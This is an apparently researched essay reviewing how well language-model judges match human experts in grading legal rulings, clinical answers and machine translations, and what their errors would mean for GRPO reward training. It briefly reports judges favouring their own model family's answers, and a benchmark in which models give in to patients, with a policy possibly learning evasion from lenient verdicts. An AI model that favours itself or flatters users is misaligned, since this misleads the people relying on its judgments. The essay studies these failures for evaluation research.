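### Three rulings and a twelve-point answer key

A reference was not enough in a test on Polish law. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public procurement, and its entrance exam includes writing a ruling on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, write this ruling under exam conditions. The official examining committee graded the rulings out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

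GPT-4o graded the same three rulings. Its prompt contained eight scoring criteria drawn from the official exam documents. It also contained a twelve-point key with the correct conclusions, most with the legal provisions behind them. According to the key, for example, the appeal was filed on time because the deadline fell on a Saturday, the correct fee was 15,000 zlotys, and the buyer should have asked the appellant to supply missing documents under Article 107(2).

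| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: GPT-4o | Bielik: committee | Bielik: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the ruling (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
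| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

All three rulings failed with the committee and passed comfortably with GPT-4o. The two graders nearly agreed on the style and language of the stronger pair. They were furthest apart on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave no points at all and GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 every time. (On the row for logic they may not have graded quite the same thing. GPT-4o's prompt described that criterion as the precision and enforceability of the operative part. This affects at most ten points.)

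GPT-4o's written comments show several failures. The committee found that Claude's ruling cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the ruling's provisions as "correctly referenced". All three rulings named a three-member panel although the case called for a single member. The key covered this point, but none of GPT-4o's comments mentions it. The committee also said that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o mostly criticised GPT-4.1's ruling for missing headings, long sentences and thin explanations.

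GPT-4o identified the central mistake in Bielik's ruling, which relied on Article 107(3) when it should have considered Article 107(2), the provision that decides the case. But it called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points. Even with the correct law available for comparison, it underestimated how much the error mattered.

The committee members themselves found the rulings convincing at first and saw the faults only on closer reading. They worried that GPT-4.1's polished text in particular could mislead an inexperienced lawyer.

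The inflated scores would do less damage in training than the table suggests. If one policy had written all three rulings, GRPO would turn the committee's scores into advantages of +0.97 for GPT-4.1's ruling, +0.40 for Claude's and −1.38 for Bielik's. GPT-4o's scores would give +0.16, +1.14 and −1.30. The extra 50 to 80 points mostly disappear, and the worst ruling still ranks last. The top two rulings swap places, but only because of a two-point difference. GPT-4o's scores would not help the policy learn to cite the law correctly, and neither would the committee's, since it gave all three rulings zero for this.

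The study is very small, with one case, three rulings and one judge. The committee also knew that AI had written the rulings, because legal restrictions prevented a blind test. Its members said the texts were so far below human work that knowing this made no difference. Some bias is possible, but it would hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points or the citation of non-existent articles.

### Why the answer key didn't work

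In *No Free Labels*, a reference covered nearly everything that could go wrong. The lease question has one correct figure and one line of reasoning that leads to it, so a judge can mark an answer wrong if it finds a mismatch. But a ruling can contain errors that no key anticipates. Although the twelve points gave the correct provisions, they couldn't list every false citation a model might make. To catch an invented article, GPT-4o would have needed to know the Polish statute or look it up.

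The form of the verdict was also different. In *No Free Labels*, the human markers failed any answer that contained a mistake, and the judges only had to say correct or incorrect. GPT-4o had to convert its findings into marks, and its prompt did not explain how the twelve points of the key related to the 30 marks for legal provisions. The comment on Article 107 suggests that this conversion failed even when the comparison succeeded. *DTScribe* (2026), which uses language models to draft reports on digital twins, similarly conjectures that judges may be better at checking whether a reference text supports a statement than at giving a quality score based on several criteria.

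*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) had much better results with narrower legal decisions. It tested eight AI systems on questions about the EU's AI Act, with a judge deciding whether answers met individual correctness criteria. A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of around 6 percent, and questions about a regulation are easier to grade than a full ruling. Still, the result makes it unlikely that legal subject matter alone caused the failure in Poland.

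Karp and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They could have asked GPT-4o twelve yes-or-no questions, one for each point of the key, and compared the result with its overall scores. GPT-4o may also have been too weak a judge for the task.

### German exam cases and drilling reports

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a newer judge can grade long legal answers much better. It uses exam cases in German law, where students must name the relevant norm, define its elements, apply them to the facts and state the result. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, read the case, a full reference solution and the answer, then scored ten aspects of the answer, most of which correspond to steps in this method, for a total out of 100.

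To check the judge, the team took 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person working with AI, and one from a model. Three legal graders marked each solution without knowing where it came from.

GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated with the graders' average at 0.76, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60 with theirs. Its scores were neither higher nor lower than the graders' on average, in sharp contrast to GPT-4o's in the Polish study. It typically missed the graders' average by 10.8 points. The highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so part of that error reflects the graders' own disagreement about the right mark.

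The correlation fell to 0.64 on model-written solutions, the kind of text a reward model or judge grades in training. To test whether the judge could replace a human grader, Nagl and colleagues counted how many of the five blind graders it matched or beat, using the mark of the person who wrote the case as the standard. It matched or beat three of the five on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. All six judges they tested did worse on model-written solutions, though with only 15 such solutions, the size of the drop is uncertain.

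BenGER and the Polish study differ in too many ways to show why BenGER's judge did better. BenGER had a newer judge, a complete model solution instead of a key, and criteria that follow the steps of the reasoning, and any of these could have helped. The comparison does show that length and legal content alone don't prevent a judge from grading an answer well.

Even comparing an answer directly with a reference takes some ability. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied a system that turns sensor data from oil and gas wells into sentences for daily drilling reports. The judge scored how well each sentence matched a reference from 0 to 10, using eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on naming the right operation. In one example, the reference describes work with a 12¼-inch assembly between 6,213 and 6,401 feet, while the system's sentence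 gives a 12½-inch hole and a depth of 6,250 to 6,350 feet. A judge that doesn't check the numbers could miss the difference.

Benzine and colleagues found that small judges failed to track numbers and terminology, even with detailed criteria. They concluded that only models with about 70 billion parameters or more could do this reliably. Detailed instructions written with experts' help improved the larger judges considerably but could make small ones less reliable, because a mistake on one criterion directly affected the weighted score. They also recommend that ordinary code, rather than the judge, add up the weights.

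The small judges in *No Free Labels* did better with a reference answer, perhaps because they only had to decide whether each response was right. Grading a drilling sentence is less simple, because it can be partly right in eight ways.

### Results with newer judges

The judges in the three older studies are all out of date. Szymanski and colleagues used GPT-4, Karp and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the April 2026 version of *No Free Labels* still relies on GPT-4o and other models from 2024. Adding a judge to that last study is expensive, because professionals would first have to mark the new model's own answers. GPT-5.4-mini, the main judge in BenGER, is no longer current either, because OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. The drilling study's conclusion about 70 billion parameters may also be out of date, since newer small models can often do what once required a large one.

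Newer judges still accept plausible answers when they are asked too broad a question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined models' explanations for denying a request, and used an exact method to check whether changing the facts named in each explanation would get the request approved. Three judges, asked whether the reasons were correct, rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, and 0.5 is chance.

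The same judges also rated whether acting on the explanation would work. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 on this question and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The two stronger judges could work out the answer once the prompt asked for it, but the weakest apparently couldn't. A developer would not have known which of the three to trust without the exact check.

When asked narrow questions, a current judge can agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 assessed which claims appeared in answers to scientific questions. Its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. This is a modest standard to beat, because the experts' agreement with each other fell below the threshold the team had set in advance for an adequate judge.

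None of these newer studies repeats the central comparison in *No Free Labels*, which requires knowing which questions a judge can answer and having it grade responses with and without a reference. A stronger judge should get fewer questions wrong, but it could grade responses to those questions as poorly as GPT-4o did. BenGER can't show whether this happens, because its judges had a reference solution for every exam case.

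## Agreement with clinicians, and clinicians' disagreement with each other

The human graders in BenGER often gave the same exam solution very different marks, so no judge could have matched them all. Low agreement between a judge and experts can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that the experts disagree with each other, or both. Medical research is useful for separating these explanations because many studies also measured how well clinicians agree with each other.

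### Structured and unstructured tasks

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, most from 2025 or later. Agreement between language-model judges and human experts was lower on less structured tasks.

| Type of task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation, such as checking that a record is complete | 0.82–0.93 |
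| Semi-structured assessment | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning, such as assessing a diagnosis | 0.47–0.71 |

These ranges mix several measures of agreement, so they are only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues also report a wider range for diagnostic reasoning, 0.47 to 0.90, so some judges did well even there. The direction of the trend is easier to believe than its size, because the direction has a simple explanation.

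In a structured task, the judge looks for something specific in the text, but when it assesses a diagnosis, no single line of text is decisive. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of ten models that voted on whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. The jury had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories that physicians used, and matched them 93.1 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.852). *Artificial Authority* attributes judges' successes to explicit, observable criteria.

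The review's evidence is mostly about general judges, since 43 of the 49 studies used judges without medical specialisation. Checks on the judges were limited. Thirty-six studies did not test for bias, and 13 had no human evaluators. Among the 36 studies that did have human evaluators, the median number was three. Only three studies used the judge's scores to train a model.

None of the 49 studies examined whether the judge had the patient's wider history or used it properly. A discharge summary can look complete while contradicting the medication record or omitting a critical pending test result. Neither a judge nor a physician given only the summary can detect these errors, so agreement between them may show only that the text is convincing.

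### How clinicians' disagreement limits the scores

For HealthBench, both physicians and a model decided whether answers met particular criteria. The measure of agreement was macro F1, which builds on two quantities. For the label "met", precision is the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

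Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Suppose 80 of 100 criteria are met and a grader marks all 100 as met. The grader is right 80 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.44. Flipping a coin would score about the same on these criteria, and would score 0.5 if the two labels were equally common.

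Li and colleagues report that macro F1 on HealthBench ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but at the low end of both ranges, agreement was not far above chance.

MedHELM, another medical benchmark, uses a jury to rate answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. It measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' ICC with each other was 0.43.

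Li and colleagues say that legitimate disagreement between experts makes such figures a ceiling. There is a ceiling, but it is higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. Suppose each clinician's score is the answer's true quality plus some independent error, and that each clinician's scores have a variance of 1. An ICC of 0.43 between clinicians then means that true quality accounts for 0.43 of that variance. A perfect judge would give the true scores, which have a variance of 0.43 and a covariance of 0.43 with each clinician's scores. Its ICC with one clinician would be the covariance divided by the average of the two variances, which is 0.43 ÷ ((1 + 0.43) ÷ 2), or about 0.60.

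By this calculation, the MedHELM jury did slightly better than another clinician would have, but still fell well short of a perfect judge. The calculation assumes that every answer has one true score. If clinicians disagree because they hold different but equally defensible standards, no single true score exists, and a developer has to choose whose standard to train on.

A looser measure of agreement, such as counting scores within one point of each other, can make a judge look better than it is. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury's scores for clinical helpfulness were within one point of clinicians' scores 80 percent of the time, while clinicians were within one point of each other 63 percent of the time. Such a measure suits a broad quality check but is less suitable for a reward, because GRPO turns small score differences between answers into advantages.

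### Equal agreement with different errors

A judge can agree with clinicians as often as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. Suppose two physicians label 100 answers safe or unsafe and disagree on 20. A judge agrees with each physician on 80 answers, the same rate at which they agree with each other. It therefore disagrees with each on 20 answers, for 40 disagreements in total. The disputed answers account for 20 of these, because on each one the judge sides with one physician against the other. The remaining 20 come from ten answers on which the physicians agree and the judge contradicts both.

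A third physician with the same agreement rates as the judge would also contradict the other two on ten answers. But that physician's ten errors might be scattered slips, while the judge's ten might all be failures to spot dangerous drug interactions. These cases have the same agreement rates but affect training differently, because scattered errors tend to average out over many answers, while a repeated error pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

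*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents. It then examined what would change if gpt-oss-120b, one of the judges that agreed most with the experts, replaced the expert panel. The model's rating differed from the panel's in 57.2 percent of decisions, and on most criteria nearly all the errors were in the same direction. In summaries of medical reports, it rated succinctness too high by an average of 1.31 points on a five-point scale and accuracy too high by 0.66, but thoroughness too low by 0.48.

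Errors that are the same for every summary cancel out in GRPO, but the judge's errors are still a problem. If it gives nearly every summary a high mark for succinctness, the policy has little difference between summaries to learn from. Its opposite errors on different criteria also change the balance between those criteria, so adding material could raise a summary's reward more than the experts would allow.

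Pakull and colleagues report that the judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. Their measure compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the experts' ratings, so it is automatically stricter when the experts all give the same rating. The average size of the judges' errors fell slightly as expert agreement rose. The judges therefore weren't clearly worse on cases where the experts agreed, but expert disagreement can't explain their errors on those cases.

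*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with two clinicians on whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty when a question lacked important facts. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In a sample of 50, GPT-5.5 accepted 17 answers that this clinician rejected, and its kappa with the clinician was 0.26. Requiring all four judges to approve an answer roughly halved the number of wrongly accepted answers and raised kappa to 0.56. Some gap is inevitable when the comparison is with the stricter of two people, but using these verdicts as a reward would encourage a policy to sound surer than it should.

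### German flashcards

The best case for replacing a physician with a language-model judge comes from a large study of short answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 medical flashcards with one missing term and had five models fill the gap. Ten physicians and nine judges, who could all see the flashcard's answer, then marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The marking still took some judgment. For example, "O negative" is correct for the universal blood donor, but plain "O" is too vague.

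All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1 percent of the time on average, a kappa of 0.612. A majority vote removes some individual errors, so this figure isn't the right one to compare with a judge's agreement with the majority. Philipp and colleagues therefore also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of all ten.

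The judge scored very close to a typical physician, although the margin of error (0.619 to 0.754) is wide enough to allow a meaningful difference in either direction. The choice of judge mattered a great deal, since the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.327. Combining judges hardly helped, as the best group of five beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.001, even though the team selected and tested the group on the same questions. The judges ran with little or no reasoning, so these figures may understate what they could do.

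Five of the judges also marked their own answers. Four accepted them more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own about 4 points less often. Judges also marked other models from their own family more favourably in five of six comparisons. Some of this may be general leniency, because the comparison doesn't adjust for how often each judge accepted other models' answers. Either way, the choice of judge could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

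Physicians and judges differed most in how they handled uncertainty. Both had instructions to abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer confidently. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 answers.

The judges may have had enough information to mark every answer, since they were given the flashcard's answer. The study doesn't test whether abstaining would have removed their errors, but it shows that a developer can't rely on a judge to abstain when it lacks the information to mark an answer simply because the prompt allows it. If these judges were used in training, every answer would receive a reward, including those that a physician would have declined to mark.

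### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Agreement was much weaker when judges had to rate whole answers on broad qualities. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, according to *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written second opinions.

Community health workers in Rwanda submitted questions like those they would ask when seeking clinical advice, and language models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan clinicians rated 524 of the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and potential for demographic bias. The five language-model judges received the same rubric and four examples of human scores.

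Claude 4.1 Opus did best, matching the clinicians on four of the eleven criteria. MedGemma, the only medically specialised model, matched them on three. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

"Matching" here means that the judge's average score on a criterion was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average, with 95 percent probability. A judge can pass this test by overrating some answers and underrating others. It can also fail only because it scores every answer too low by the same amount, which wouldn't matter in GRPO. For training, it matters more whether judge and clinician put answers in the same order. On a measure of rank agreement where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, judge-clinician pairs averaged 0.24, pairs of clinicians 0.37, and pairs of judges 0.51. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily,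 followed the same pattern at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.53.

The clinicians disagreed with each other a great deal, and the judges' scores differed from theirs even more. The judges agreed with each other, which shows that they rated answers in a common way that the clinicians didn't share. The comparison somewhat favours the clinicians, because they discussed any scores more than one point apart before settling on final ones, and the judges had no such step.

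The clinicians' ratings may also be biased. The clinicians favoured answers written by clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family. Those answers may have suited Rwandan conditions better, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style. Williams and colleagues point out that a judge could disagree with clinicians because its rating is closer to the truth, and that medicine often has no independent standard for deciding which rating is right.

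That defence is less plausible for demographic bias. Nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw bias in some of the answers. Because the judges' scores barely vary, including them in a reward would teach the policy almost nothing about avoiding bias.

Combining judges into a jury improved the results only a little. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit these same clinicians' scores. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion.

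HealthBench produced a much more favourable result. Williams and colleagues note that its developers found GPT-4.1 equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria they tested, and suggest that the form of the rubric may explain the difference. HealthBench graders decide, yes or no, whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as naming a drug and its dose. With the Rwandan rubric, graders give ratings from 1 to 5 on qualities that apply to any medical answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work, outside medicine, that also found better results with criteria written for each question.

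More detail in the prompt doesn't always help. When Pakull and colleagues added rules explaining how to apply each broad criterion, the ratings of all their judges moved further from the experts' ratings. Examples of expert ratings brought three judges closer. The rules may have lengthened the prompt without making the criteria something the judges could look up in the text.

### One criterion at a time

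Bokov and colleagues conclude from such results that developers should check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. They tuned their own judge's prompts on physicians' ratings and tested it on other cases, where its accuracy varied by criterion. On a scale from 0 to 3, its average error was 0.33 points for whether the panel had the right specialists, 0.63 for factual grounding and 1.67 for the quality of the clinical conclusion.

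An error of 1.67 is very large, since giving every answer 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. The measure includes a penalty, apparently for cases where the judge failed to give a score, which may account for part of the error. Tuning the prompt nearly halved the error on factual grounding but did not reduce the error on the conclusion. The benchmark paper reports clinical conclusions as the main weakness of the models it tested, with an average score of about 1.4. Since the judge was least accurate on this criterion, its errors could partly explain the low scores.

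An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral", which concerns whether the reply directs the user to help. Judging embellishment takes more interpretation than checking whether a reply mentions a doctor or a crisis line.

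A judge may also never use one of its labels. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the model gave in (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936), and the physicians agreed with each other equally well. But one physician labelled 5 of the 95 conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled 10, while the panel never used that label. The panel counted more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it probably mistook some evasions for appropriate refusals. A policy trained on those verdicts could learn to evade the question.

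At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 agreed closely with a clinician on the narrow extraction tasks in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, with a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. Only one clinician checked the results, so the study could not measure how often a second would have disagreed.

In the same study, clinicians did the harder job of rating how much harm each bad recommendation could cause, from none to death. Two clinicians who rated the same 114 recommendations agreed on 78.1 percent of them (kappa 0.716). This was a sensible way to divide the work, because clinicians rated each recommendation once, in advance, and the judge could then look for those recommendations in thousands of answers without having to assess the danger itself.

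For a reward with several criteria, a developer would need three figures for each criterion: the judge's agreement with clinicians, the clinicians' agreement with each other, and how often the judge errs in each direction. Those figures may hold only for the kind of document the developer measured them on. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, the same judge with the same style of prompt overrated the usefulness of medical report summaries by about half a point and underrated that of nursing summaries by a fifth of a point.

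## Ranking whole systems and scoring single translations

A judge can rank models correctly even when it grades their individual answers badly. Machine translation has some of the best evidence on this, because researchers there have compared automatic evaluators with human ratings for well over a decade. They do this at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where teams enter prompted judges or dedicated metrics and the organisers compare their scores with human ratings of the same translations.

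The organisers test evaluators at two levels. At the segment level, the evaluator scores a single translation of a piece of text, which used to be a sentence and is now a longer passage. At the system level, the organisers average the evaluator's scores across each system's translations and check whether the averages rank the systems correctly. A developer choosing between two finished systems needs system-level accuracy. Segment-level accuracy matters more in training, because each translation gets its own reward.

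### How errors cancel in an average

Suppose system A's translations are always two points better than system B's on a 100-point scale, and a judge's score for any translation is off by a random amount, typically 15 points. On a single segment, the judge scores A's translation higher only about 54 percent of the time. Over 1,000 segments the errors mostly cancel, and A's average score is higher more than 99 percent of the time.

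The errors don't cancel within a GRPO group. Here the same judge scores four translations of one segment:

| Translation | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score | Correct advantage | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | −12 | 73 | +1.37 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 82 | +6 | 88 | +0.34 | +0.93 |
| 3 | 80 | +9 | 89 | −0.34 | +1.06 |
| 4 | 77 | −3 | 74 | −1.37 | −0.93 |

The average of the judge's scores is exactly right, at 81. But training makes the best translation less likely and reinforces the third-best most.

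Over a long training run, truly random errors in the judge's scores mainly slow learning. If true quality within a group varies by about 3 points and the judge's errors by about 15, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.2.

Repeated errors are worse, and they can distort system rankings too. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on the company's translation models, scored many systems by averaging the scores of two judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, in reasoning mode, got the top score, 94.09. A third judge, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked the same system fourth. The first two judges may have favoured DeepSeek's translations, or GPT-OSS-120B may have undervalued them. Scoring more text wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a preference for one system's style doesn't average out.

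### WMT26: general judges lead at both levels

At the latest conference, in October 2026, the best general judges beat conventional metrics both at ranking whole systems and at scoring single translations. WMT (2026) covered 21 language pairs and asked teams with limited computing power to prioritise eight, including Czech to German, English to Egyptian Arabic and English to Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the organisers' results for those eight.

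| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | trained metric, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | character overlap with reference | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | trained metric, with reference | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | older general judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
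| COMETKiwi-22 | trained metric, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The segment-level figure is the correlation between the gap in the evaluator's scores and the gap in the human scores, across pairs of translations that people rated side by side. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The system-level figure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes each pair of systems and compares the confidence that one is better based on the human ratings with the confidence based on the evaluator's scores. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column, and 0.924 and 0.736 don't show that Gemini was better at one level than at the other.

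The order of the evaluators changes between the columns. The older Llama judge ranked systems better than COMET-22 but scored single translations considerably worse. ChrF, which counts short strings of characters that a translation shares with the reference, came within 0.034 of Gemini at ranking systems, but its segment-level correlation was 0.135 lower than Gemini's. A developer who compared chrF with Gemini only on system rankings could easily conclude that chrF would make nearly as good a reward.

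The segment-level measure suits GRPO because both depend on differences between translations of the same text. However, the WMT pairs come from different systems, and a policy's own translations are likely to be closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the top-ranked official entry. The WMT (2026) task description lists it among the baselines the organisers planned to run themselves. So a general judge with no training for translation outscored every dedicated evaluator entered for these eight pairs. However, the trained metrics in the table are several years old, and the table includes no recent version of MetricX, Google's metric, so the result is weaker evidence against a dedicated evaluator built on a current model.

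The prompt mattered less than the model. Tencent gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a detailed translation rubric, which raised the segment-level figure from 0.736 to 0.744 and lowered the system-level figure from 0.924 to 0.920.

Size may not matter much either. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) had already found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. Their judges produced a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. The Llama judge in the table has 70 billion parameters and did much worse than the newer judges at the segment level, so age seems to have mattered more than size.

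### WMT25: simple metrics win on single segments

A year earlier, the segment-level result was the opposite. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts that the organisers had selected for difficulty.

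For 14 of the pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". Two people rated each translation. For the other two pairs, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean, the score came from the errors alone, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

Strong language-model judges led at the system level. Segment-level scores measured how often an evaluator agreed with the raters about which of two translations of the same text was better, or that they were equally good. The reference-based baselines chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 made up the top three groups at this level. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the translation with the reference using numerical representations of meaning. None of the three was trained on human ratings of translations, yet they outranked metrics that were, including some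 that had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and said it needed further analysis.

Several things changed between the two conferences, and any of them could have reversed the order:

- **The judges.** WMT25 entrants used models such as GPT-4.1 mini and o3, which are far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026 the Llama judge still trailed chrF at both levels, which fits this explanation.
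- **The references.** In 2025, professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 pairs. In 2026, the references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. A metric that measures similarity to a reference could easily suffer from this change.
- **The human ratings.** In 2026, raters saw three translations of the same text at once, which should make their comparisons more consistent. Noisy ratings make every evaluator look worse and can scramble the order.
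- **The measure.** WMT25 counted correct choices, while WMT26 used a correlation, which gives more weight to large differences in quality.

Access to reference translations probably explains part of the 2025 result. All three winning baselines used a reference, while prompted judges such as GEMBA-v2 and TASER-No-Ref did not. *No Free Labels* found that giving a weak judge a good reference can help more than switching to a stronger judge, and chrF may have benefited from its reference in a similar way.

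### How often a current judge picks the better translation

A test in *Hy-MT3* shows more directly than a correlation how often a judge is wrong. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to make the gold scores. Tencent's pair of judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, agreed with the gold scores about which of two translations was better 59.9 percent of the time.

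The annotators averaged 54.7 percent, and only three of them beat the judges, even though the gold standard included their own scores. The judges did well compared with a single annotator, but as a source of rewards they would still put two translations of the same text in the wrong order, or fail to distinguish them, about 40 percent of the time.

The judges' scores were also very stable. When Tencent ran them ten times on the same translation, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. These figures compare one evaluator repeating itself with ten people who have different opinions, though *Hy-MT3* presents the gap as an advantage over people. If the judges give nearly the same score each time and often choose the wrong translation, most of their errors recur from run to run, so averaging several runs would use more compute and correct few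 of them.

### Training an evaluator for translation

Researchers usually improve accuracy on single translations by training an evaluator on human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues) describes Google's two entries to WMT25, both made by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open general-purpose language model, on public WMT data.

MetricX-25 replaces Gemma's text output with a layer that outputs a single number. It is trained on source texts and their translations to predict both kinds of human WMT rating, the 0-to-100 score and the score calculated from marked errors. GemSpanEval keeps the text output and lists each error in a translation with its severity and category.

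MetricX-25 scores are convenient as rewards because they require little compute and can take any value, so ties are rare. But a developer can't give MetricX-25 extra requirements, such as a client's preference for a formal tone or the need to keep formatting tags intact in text from a video game. *Hy-MT3* notes that one broken tag can crash a game. A developer can put such requirements in a general judge's prompt, while MetricX-25 would need new ratings and more training to account for them.

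Trained metrics also become outdated. COMET-22 was trained mostly on human ratings from 2017 to 2019, before language models did most of the translating. It may have performed poorly in 2026 partly because translation systems now make different kinds of errors.

In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) specialised a judge without training it. Their method, Specialist AutoMQM, relies on researchers reusing the same test sets. For each source text, human raters have already marked the errors in earlier systems' translations. The method puts those translations and their marked errors into the prompt as examples, then asks the judge to mark the errors in a new system's translation of the same text.

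If three earlier systems translated an idiom word for word and raters marked each attempt as a major error, a judge given those ratings can catch the same mistake in a fourth system's translation without knowledge of the idiom. At marking errors, Specialist AutoMQM beat XCOMET, then the leading metric, by 54 percent on the WMT23 test set and 119 percent on WMT24.

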